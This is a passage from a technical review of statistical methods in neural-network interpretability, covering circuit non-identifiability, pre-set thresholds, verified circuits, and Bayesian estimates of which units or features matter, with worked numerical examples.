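Most of these cancel out, and the output is x₂. The circuit {v₁} computes x₂ directly. The circuit {v₂, v₄} also computes it, since x₁ ⊕ (x₁ ⊕ x₂) = x₂. Both circuits agree with the network on all four possible inputs, so there is no further data to collect. Neither contains anything unnecessary, and their Jaccard index is 0.

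Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, looked for this problem in trained networks small enough to search exhaustively. One network had two hidden layers of three units and computed XOR perfectly. The team listed every circuit, checked which ones reproduced the network's behaviour, and looked for logic gates that could describe the units in each. They also started from candidate algorithms and used interventions to test whether groups of units corresponded to each algorithm's intermediate steps.

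Neither approach gave a unique answer. Many circuits reproduced the behaviour without error, and a single circuit had several valid interpretations. Two different algorithms each passed the intervention test perfectly in more than one place in the network.

One circuit can have two interpretations. Suppose two units both compute the sum of the inputs, which is 0, 1 or 2. A unit computes OR with a cut-off of 0.5 and AND with a cut-off of 1.5. XOR is true when OR is true and AND is false. A researcher can therefore label the first unit OR and the second AND, or the other way round, and both descriptions fit every input.

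Nobody can run an exhaustive search on a language model, so the evidence there is indirect. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard tried seven search settings on the greater-than task in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. Six gave circuits with almost the same error, 19% or 20%, but one of these, a 10-edge circuit, shared only three edges with the most typical circuit, which had 28 edges. They say such results are consistent with non-identifiability but do not prove it, since noise and approximation error can also produce different circuits.

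Conversely, a search that breaks ties in a fixed way would return {v₁} from the XOR network every time. The Jaccard index would be 1, but the researcher would never learn about {v₂, v₄}.

Bayat Makou and colleagues explain in their review of earlier work that the kind of intervention can also determine what a search finds. Like ablation, corrupting components one at a time misses redundant ones. Restoring components one at a time in a corrupted run misses those that work only together.

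Whether this matters depends on the purpose. Méloux and colleagues consider a pragmatic standard under which an explanation only has to predict or control the model's behaviour. Several explanations can meet this standard at once. That seems sufficient for someone who wants to steer a model, but it is not sufficient for an auditor who claims to have found the route by which the model reached a decision.

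### Thresholds fixed in advance

One remedy for flexible analysis is to set numerical standards before looking at the results. McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, did this for a 104,448-parameter transformer that tracks nested brackets. McCann compared the network with a specification of its mechanism, then applied the same specification to four retrained networks with the same input and output weights. In the table, KL divergence measures how much two sets of probabilities differ.

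| Measure | Threshold | Original network | Retrained networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in predictions (KL divergence) | Below 0.0001 | 0.00017 | 0.00002–0.00019; three of four pass |
| Largest average squared difference in weights | Below 0.001 | 0 | 0.26–0.30 |
| Correlation of predicted and measured patching effects | Above 0.99 | 0.9996 | 0.52–0.69 |
| Correlation of predicted and measured ablation losses | Above 0.99 | 0.9997 | 0.52–0.69 |

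McCann acknowledges that the original network passed the last three tests trivially. McCann had planned to compile the specification from a program but instead used the trained network itself, with a role assigned to each part, so the difference in weights had to be zero. McCann had also planned to predict the ablation effects with a gradient approximation, but those predictions correlated negatively with the measured effects in three of five networks. McCann then switched to a method whose predictions equal the ablation effects by a mathematical identity, apart from rounding.

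Fixing the thresholds in advance therefore protected only the first test, which the network narrowly failed. Without a stated threshold, it would have been easy to call a divergence of 0.00017 an excellent match. The test can also distinguish a good description from a bad one, since a deliberately damaged copy of the network had a divergence about 1,000 times higher. The other tests would have been informative only if McCann had also fixed the specification and the prediction method in advance.

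The retrained networks test the other standards, and all four fail. Most of the networks behave almost exactly as specified, but the effects of their components are only moderately predictable from the specification. A mechanism found in one network may not carry over to another that does the same task equally well.

McCann proposes that such networks differ mainly by a rotation of their activations. An autoencoder trained on one network reconstructed another's activations worse than a constant would, but after a fitted rotation it explained 98–99% of the variance in the bracket networks. In a control test, the same autoencoders explained 94–98% of the variance of random noise with the same average and correlations as the real activations. Good reconstruction after a rotation is therefore weak evidence that the networks share individual features.

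### Guarantees over a region of inputs

Another remedy is to prove that a circuit agrees with the model instead of testing it on a sample. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* does this for small image classifiers. The user chooses some pictures, a region of slightly altered versions around each one, and a tolerance for the difference in output. The algorithm removes components one at a time. After each removal, a verification program checks whether the circuit and the full network could differ by more than the tolerance on any of the infinitely many pictures in these regions. If they could, the algorithm restores the component.

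On four image data sets, the team compared this with an ordinary search that checked only sampled pictures. Only 9.5% to 46.5% of the ordinary circuits stayed within the tolerance throughout the region, while all the verified circuits did, as verification guarantees. The verified circuits were only slightly larger, with about 16 units instead of 13 for handwritten digits. But verification took between 3 and 50 minutes per circuit on average, while the ordinary search took less than a third of a second. Current verifiers also cannot handle large language models.

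A second version of the method guarantees agreement for every value that the removed components can take on inputs in the region, not only when they are set to zero or to their averages. When the team tested circuits found with zero or mean ablation against this standard, between 33% and 63% passed.

*Certified Circuits* (2026) instead finds circuits that are provably stable under a limited number of changes to the data set. It repeats the search with random parts of the data deleted, keeps the components that appear often enough, and makes no decision on borderline ones. For each of 100 ImageNet classes, the circuits were nearly the same across 40 runs. But each run already combines 1,000 random deletions, so this agreement mostly shows that 1,000 is enough to average out the randomness.

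Neither guarantee makes a circuit unique. In the XOR example, {v₁} and {v₂, v₄} would both pass even the strictest verification, because each agrees with the network on every possible input.

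## Bayesian estimates of which units matter

To calculate the probability that a feature matters, a researcher has to say how probable that claim was before the experiment (the prior) and how probable the data would be if the claim were true and if it were false (the likelihood). Bayes' theorem then gives the probability after the experiment (the posterior), which is different from a p-value or a stability score.

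### Sixteen out of twenty, with a prior

In the invented data set, ablating a feature lowered the score on 16 of 20 prompts. Under the null hypothesis, a fall is as likely as a rise, and the probability of exactly 16 falls is 4,845/1,048,576 = 0.0046. The researcher also has to specify the alternative. Suppose she considers every rate of falls from 0% to 100% equally likely. Every count from 0 to 20 then has the same probability, 1/21 = 0.048. The Bayes factor is the ratio of the two probabilities, 0.048/0.0046 = 10.3.

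Multiplying the prior odds by the Bayes factor gives the posterior odds. If the feature had an even prior chance of having an effect, the posterior odds are 10.3 to 1, a probability of 91%. If only one candidate in 100 has an effect, they are 10.3 to 99, or about 9%. A low base rate lowers this probability, just as it lowers the probability that a deception alarm is correct.

The Bayes factor also depends on what the researcher assumes about the size of the effect:

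| Rate of falls if the effect is real | Bayes factor | Posterior if 1 in 2 is real | Posterior if 1 in 100 is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anything from 0% to 100% | 10.3 | 91% | 9% |
| Anything from 50% to 100% | 20.5 | 95% | 17% |
| Exactly 75% | 41 | 98% | 29% |
| Anything from 40% to 60% | 1.9 | 65% | 2% |

The best-fitting alternative is a rate of exactly 80%, which the researcher could only have picked after seeing the data. Even this alternative gives a Bayes factor of 47, which raises a prior probability of 1% to just 32%. Twenty prompts are therefore too few for a feature found in a large search, whatever we assume about the effect.

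A Bayes factor can also support the null hypothesis, which a nonsignificant p-value can't do. With 10 falls and 10 rises, the first alternative in the table gives a Bayes factor of 0.27, so the data are 3.7 times more probable if there is no effect. The last alternative, which allows only rates near 50%, gives 0.88, so the even split is evidence against a large effect but practically no evidence for or against a small one.

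### Priors as a correction for searching

Statisticians often build the null hypothesis into the prior. In a spike-and-slab prior, each variable's effect is exactly zero with some probability (the spike) and otherwise comes from a broad distribution (the slab). As *Sparsity by Default* (2026) explains, the result is a posterior inclusion probability for each variable, which is the probability that the variable is relevant. The calculation above has this form, with the spike at a 50% rate of falls.

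The prior can serve as a multiple-comparison correction. If a researcher searches 16,384 latents and expects one to have an effect, each starts with odds of 1 to 16,383. Falls on 19 of 20 prompts give a Bayes factor of about 2,500, which raises the probability of an effect to only 13%. Falls on all 20 give a factor of about 50,000 and raise the probability to 75%. If she gives every latent an even chance of having an effect, the correction disappears. Among 1,000 latents that do nothing, about 12 would then get a probability of at least 91%.

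She can estimate the share of real effects from the data instead of guessing it. *A Bayesian Framework for Quantifying Association Between Functional and Structural Data* (2026), a brain imaging paper, gives the inclusion rate its own prior for this reason. Suppose she tests 1,000 features, and 16 of them show a split at least as lopsided as 16 to 4. Chance alone would produce about 12, so only about 1% of the features seem to have an effect, and a feature with 16 falls has about a 9% probability of a real effect. If 58 features show such a split, the estimated share is about 10%, and the probability for a feature with 16 falls rises to 53%. As with the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, the conclusion about one feature depends on the results for the others.

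### Cut-offs from brain research

By convention, a Bayes factor above 3 is moderate evidence for an effect and one above 10 is strong evidence. A value below one third is evidence for the null hypothesis, and a value between one third and 3 is too weak to favour either hypothesis.

These cut-offs are common in neural decoding, where researchers train a classifier on brain recordings much as interpretability researchers train a probe on activations. In *Overlapping neural representations for the position of visible and imagined objects*, Robinson, Grootswagers and colleagues (2020) recorded scalp electrical activity from 16 people. They trained a classifier on responses to a dot that appeared in random positions, then tested it while participants followed a moving dot and kept imagining its path after it disappeared. The classifier could distinguish positions starting about 76 milliseconds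 after a visible dot appeared, and about 152 milliseconds for an imagined one. There was little evidence that it could distinguish neighbouring imagined positions.

Their prior for the alternative puts half of its probability on effects within 0.707 standard deviations of chance. This is the default width in popular software, and other decoding studies use it. Researchers agree less about how to label the strength of a Bayes factor. *Expectation Modifies the Representational Fidelity of Complex Visual Objects* counts a Bayes factor below one third as strong evidence for the null, whereas *When the Whole Is Less Than the Sum of Its Parts* calls it moderate and requires a value below one tenth for strong evidence. *Rapid visual engagement in neural processing of detailed touch interactions* avoids strict cut-offs and treats the evidence as a continuum.

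Some studies also exclude small effects from the alternative hypothesis. *Distinct neural representations of perceptual and numerical absence in the human brain* excludes effects below 0.5 standard deviations, because decoders have produced effects of up to that size in recordings from before the stimulus, when there was nothing to decode. Probes on untrained networks also do better than chance, though for a different reason, and interpretability researchers could similarly use scores from randomised networks to set the smallest effect that counts.

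The cut-offs don't correct for testing many features. With 20 prompts, a fall on 15 of them gives a Bayes factor of 3.2, and a feature with no effect produces a split at least that uneven 4.1% of the time. Among 16,384 such features, about 680 would pass the threshold of 3. *Expectation Modifies the Representational Fidelity of Complex Visual Objects* requires a Bayes factor above 3 at three successive time points before it dates the onset of decoding, which gives some protection. Latents have no natural order, so this rule has no obvious equivalent for them.

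### A distribution over ablations

*Understanding Task Representations in Neural Networks via Bayesian Ablation* (Nam, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) applies Bayes' theorem to many units at once. It uses a small network that psychologists had designed as a model of human knowledge. The network takes one of 350 animals and one of 36 tasks, such as naming the animal's behaviours or its external parts, and predicts which of 2,896 properties apply. A layer of 24 units represents the task.

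A mask specifies which of these 24 units to keep and which to set to zero, so there are 2²⁴, or about 16.8 million, masks. Ordinary ablation measures how well the network performs under a given mask. Nam and colleagues reverse this and calculate which masks are probable, given that the network performed the task correctly:

P(mask | task, correct) ∝ P(correct | task, mask) × P(mask).

The prior, P(mask), is the same for every mask. The team measured performance as the geometric mean of the share of true properties that the network accepted and the share of false properties that it rejected.

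Using this performance p directly gave a distribution that was too flat to be useful, because a mask with 95% performance was only about twice as probable as one with 50%. The team therefore replaced p with the odds p/(1 − p), which makes the first mask 19 times as probable as the second.

An example with two units shows how this works. In the first case below, the network needs unit A, and B does nothing. In the second, either unit is enough. Performance is 95% when the network has what it needs and 50% otherwise.

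| Units kept | Odds if only A matters | Odds if either is enough |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 19 | 19 |
| A only | 19 | 19 |
| B only | 1 | 19 |
| Neither | 1 | 1 |
| Probability that A was kept | 38/40 = 95% | 38/58 = 66% |
| Probability that B was kept | 20/40 = 50% | 38/58 = 66% |

A necessary unit has a probability of being kept near 100%, an irrelevant one 50%, and one that interferes with the task near zero. Ablating units one at a time would miss that the two units in the second case are redundant. The distribution shows this because the mask that removes both has a probability of only 1/58, or 2%, compared with 12% if the units were independent.

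### What the team read from the distribution

The team defines a unit's importance as 1 minus the entropy of its keep-or-remove probability, in bits. A probability of 50% gives an importance of 0, while 5% and 95% both give 0.71, so the measure doesn't distinguish a helpful unit from a harmful one. Across ten trained copies of the network, a unit's importance correlated with its activation (0.66), but many highly active units had little importance.

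The team measured how much the units depend on one another by comparing the entropy of the whole distribution with the sum of the single units' entropies. The entropy of the whole was 4.6% lower than the sum on average, which suggests that the units work mostly independently. In the two-unit example, it is 9% lower for the redundant pair.

The distribution also allows reverse inference, which here means identifying the task from the mask. Knowing that one particular unit was kept reduced the uncertainty about the task by about 4%, while knowing the whole mask reduced it by 83%. Nam and colleagues conclude that the network represents each task with a group of units, and that each unit serves several tasks. But 24 contributions of 4% would add up to about 100%, so the difference between 4% and 83% is not evidence of complicated interactions between units.

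Evaluating every mask for all 36 tasks took nearly 100 GPU-hours. To reduce the computation, the team trained a GFlowNet, a network that learns to generate objects with probabilities proportional to a given score. It starts with all the units and at each step either removes one or stops. The GFlowNet took about 1% of the computation and came close to the exact distribution, though with detectable errors. On the strictest of three measures, the GFlowNet's average fell within the sampling error of the exact distribution for only 3 of the 36 tasks.

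### Probabilities without uncertainty

In the invented example of 16 falls out of 20, the 20 prompts are a sample from a larger population, and the posterior describes the researcher's uncertainty about the rest. Nam and colleagues had no such uncertainty about the network's performance on these animals, because they tested every mask on every animal and the network always gives the same output for the same input. Their 95% probability that unit A was kept is therefore a weighted average of known results. It differs from the probability that unit A matters, and its weights come from the researchers' choices.

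One such choice is to use odds instead of plain performance. With odds, the similarities between tasks had a correlation of 0.89 with those from an ordinary comparison of activations, versus 0.66 with plain performance. The team offers this closer match as a reason to prefer odds, so it can't also serve as independent evidence that the method works.

A binomial likelihood, which treats each of the network's 1,013,600 predictions (350 animals times 2,896 properties) as an independent trial, would be more conventional. Nam and colleagues rejected it because it would give almost all the probability to a few nearly perfect masks. For example, if the likelihood is the probability that every prediction is right, a mask with 95.0% accuracy would be more than 10⁴⁶⁰ times as probable as one with 94.9%.

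The uniform prior makes every unit equally likely to be kept or removed, so the average mask removes half of the layer, and fewer than one mask in a thousand keeps 20 or more units. The odds shift some weight toward masks that keep the necessary units, but the distribution still largely describes a badly damaged network. A researcher who wants to know what a unit does in the nearly intact network could use a prior that keeps each unit with, say, 90% probability.

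Two other Bayesian methods deal with real uncertainty, but they estimate what is needed to model a data set, not which units an existing language model uses. *Neural Feature Governance* (2026) uses a spike-and-slab prior to decide which neurons to include in a network. Liu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Full Bayesian Significance Testing for Neural Networks*, train a Bayesian neural network, which has a probability distribution over its weights, and use it to test which inputs affect an outcome. In a simulation with eight inputs, their method correctly identified the one with no effect.

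### Uncertain concept scores

*Estimation of Concept Explanations Should be Uncertainty-Aware* (Piratla, Heo and colleagues, 2023) presents U-ACE, a method that estimates how important concepts such as "grass" are to an existing image classifier. The user supplies pictures and a list of words. CLIP, a separate model trained on images and text, scores how well each word fits each picture, so nobody has to label the pictures by hand.

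The first step is to estimate each concept's strength in a picture, and the error in that estimate:

strength = cos θ × cos α, error = sin θ × sin α.

The angle θ is small if CLIP finds the concept in the picture. The angle α is small if the classifier's own activations can reproduce CLIP's scores for that concept. With θ = 60° and α = 20°, the strength is 0.47 and the error 0.30. If α is instead 80° because the classifier hardly represents the concept, the strength drops to 0.09 and the error rises to 0.85.

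The second step is a linear regression that predicts the classifier's output from the concept strengths. Each concept's weight has a bell-shaped prior centred on zero, with a variance inversely proportional to the square of the concept's average error. If the two errors above were averages, the second concept's prior variance would be about an eighth of the first's, and it would take much stronger evidence to give the second concept a large weight. The team ranks concepts by the ratio of each weight's posterior mean to its posterior standard deviation.

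This prior helps when most of the candidates are irrelevant. Piratla and colleagues prove, in a simplified setting, that ordinary regression becomes exponentially less likely to rank the one relevant concept first as irrelevant ones are added. They also ran a test with 2,020 candidate words and 40 types of object, each with a known misleading cue (such as a door for "doormat"). The cue was among U-ACE's top 50 concepts for 36 types, compared with 31 and 29 for two methods without the uncertainty estimates. They acknowledge that they have only anecdotal evidence on how many of the other highly ranked concepts were wrong.

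U-ACE's scores also changed less when the team switched to a different collection of pictures, by 0.19 on average, against 0.32 to 0.41 for the other methods. The reference method, a regression on human annotations, changed by 0.41. U-ACE is therefore more stable than the standard used to judge it, partly because its prior pulls uncertain weights toward zero, which makes them more stable whether or not zero is correct.

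The likelihood is the weaker part of the method. It assumes random noise in the classifier's output, although the team acknowledges that there is none. Setting the noise close to zero would have reflected this, but the explanations looked better when an algorithm tuned the noise to fit the data. One can defend the noise as a stand-in for what the linear regression misses, but those errors are systematic, so the posterior standard deviations may be too small. The main experiments test only the rankings, not the width of the intervals.

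A more recent method has the same gap. *Informative Perturbation Selection for Uncertainty-Aware Post-hoc Explanations* (2026) presents EAGLE, which estimates the importance of a model's inputs by making the alterations expected to be most informative. Its 90% credible intervals, which have a 90% posterior probability of containing the true value, were narrower than those of two earlier Bayesian methods. Narrower intervals are an improvement only if they still contain the true importance about 90% of the time.

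### A posterior over whole explanations

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* outlines the most ambitious proposal as future work, which is to assign a probability to each complete explanation, such as a circuit. The researcher would start with a prior over the permitted explanations, perhaps favouring those with few parts. A likelihood would give the probability of the recorded activations and outputs under each explanation. The result would be a credible set, for instance the smallest collection of circuits with a combined posterior probability of 95%. The researcher could then choose the experiments most likely to shrink this set.

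Reporting a credible set of circuits would be an honest way to show non-identifiability. In the XOR network, the circuits {v₁} and {v₂, v₄} agree with the full network on every possible input. The Bayes factor between them is therefore 1, and the credible set would contain both, however many inputs the researcher tests. A prior that halves the probability for each extra component would favour {v₁} by 2 to 1, but only because of the prior. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* warns that simplicity may not single out one explanation, because the two simplest explanations in its small example are mirror images.

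The proposal does not specify the likelihood, which is a serious gap. A network's output is fixed for a given prompt, so a circuit either reproduces it exactly or has a likelihood of zero. Real circuits are only approximate, so the researcher has to assume a distribution for their errors. Suppose that two circuits' scores have root-mean-square differences of 0.10 and 0.11 from the full model's, and that she assumes normally distributed errors. After 100 prompts and with equal priors, the better circuit has a probability of 60% if she assumes a standard deviation of 0.5, and 99.997% if she assumes 0.1. She could estimate the standard deviation instead, but she would still be treating the circuit's systematic mistakes as independent random noise.

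The paper also doesn't specify a prior or a way to compute the posterior. Exact calculation is infeasible for large models because each additional unit doubles the number of masks. Nam and colleagues' experiment used 24 units. At the same rate, 34 units would take about 100,000 GPU-hours, and GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges. GFlowNets reduce the computation needed, but Nam and colleagues say that these networks also become harder to train as the number of units grows.

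### Stated assumptions and error rates

Defenders of Bayesian methods can reply that every analysis depends on assumptions and that stating a prior at least makes some of them explicit. A reader who disagrees with a prior of 1 in 100 can substitute another and recalculate. This works well for a single Bayes factor, especially if the researcher reports results for several priors, as in the table above. But a reader who objects to an invented likelihood usually can't recalculate a posterior over circuits without rerunning the analysis.

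If the researcher in the invented example fixes the alternative in advance, her Bayes factor is also an e-value, so it limits false positives no matter when she stops collecting data. This partly answers another objection from critics, that Bayesian methods don't limit how often researchers will be wrong in the long run.

A posterior probability depends on the researcher's prior and likelihood. If both are right, about 90% of the features to which she assigns a probability of 90% will have real effects. But if she assumes that 1 in 100 features has an effect and the true share is 1 in 1,000, she will report 9% for a feature with 16 falls when the correct figure is 1%. She can reduce this problem by estimating the share from the data, and she can test the whole procedure on synthetic data.
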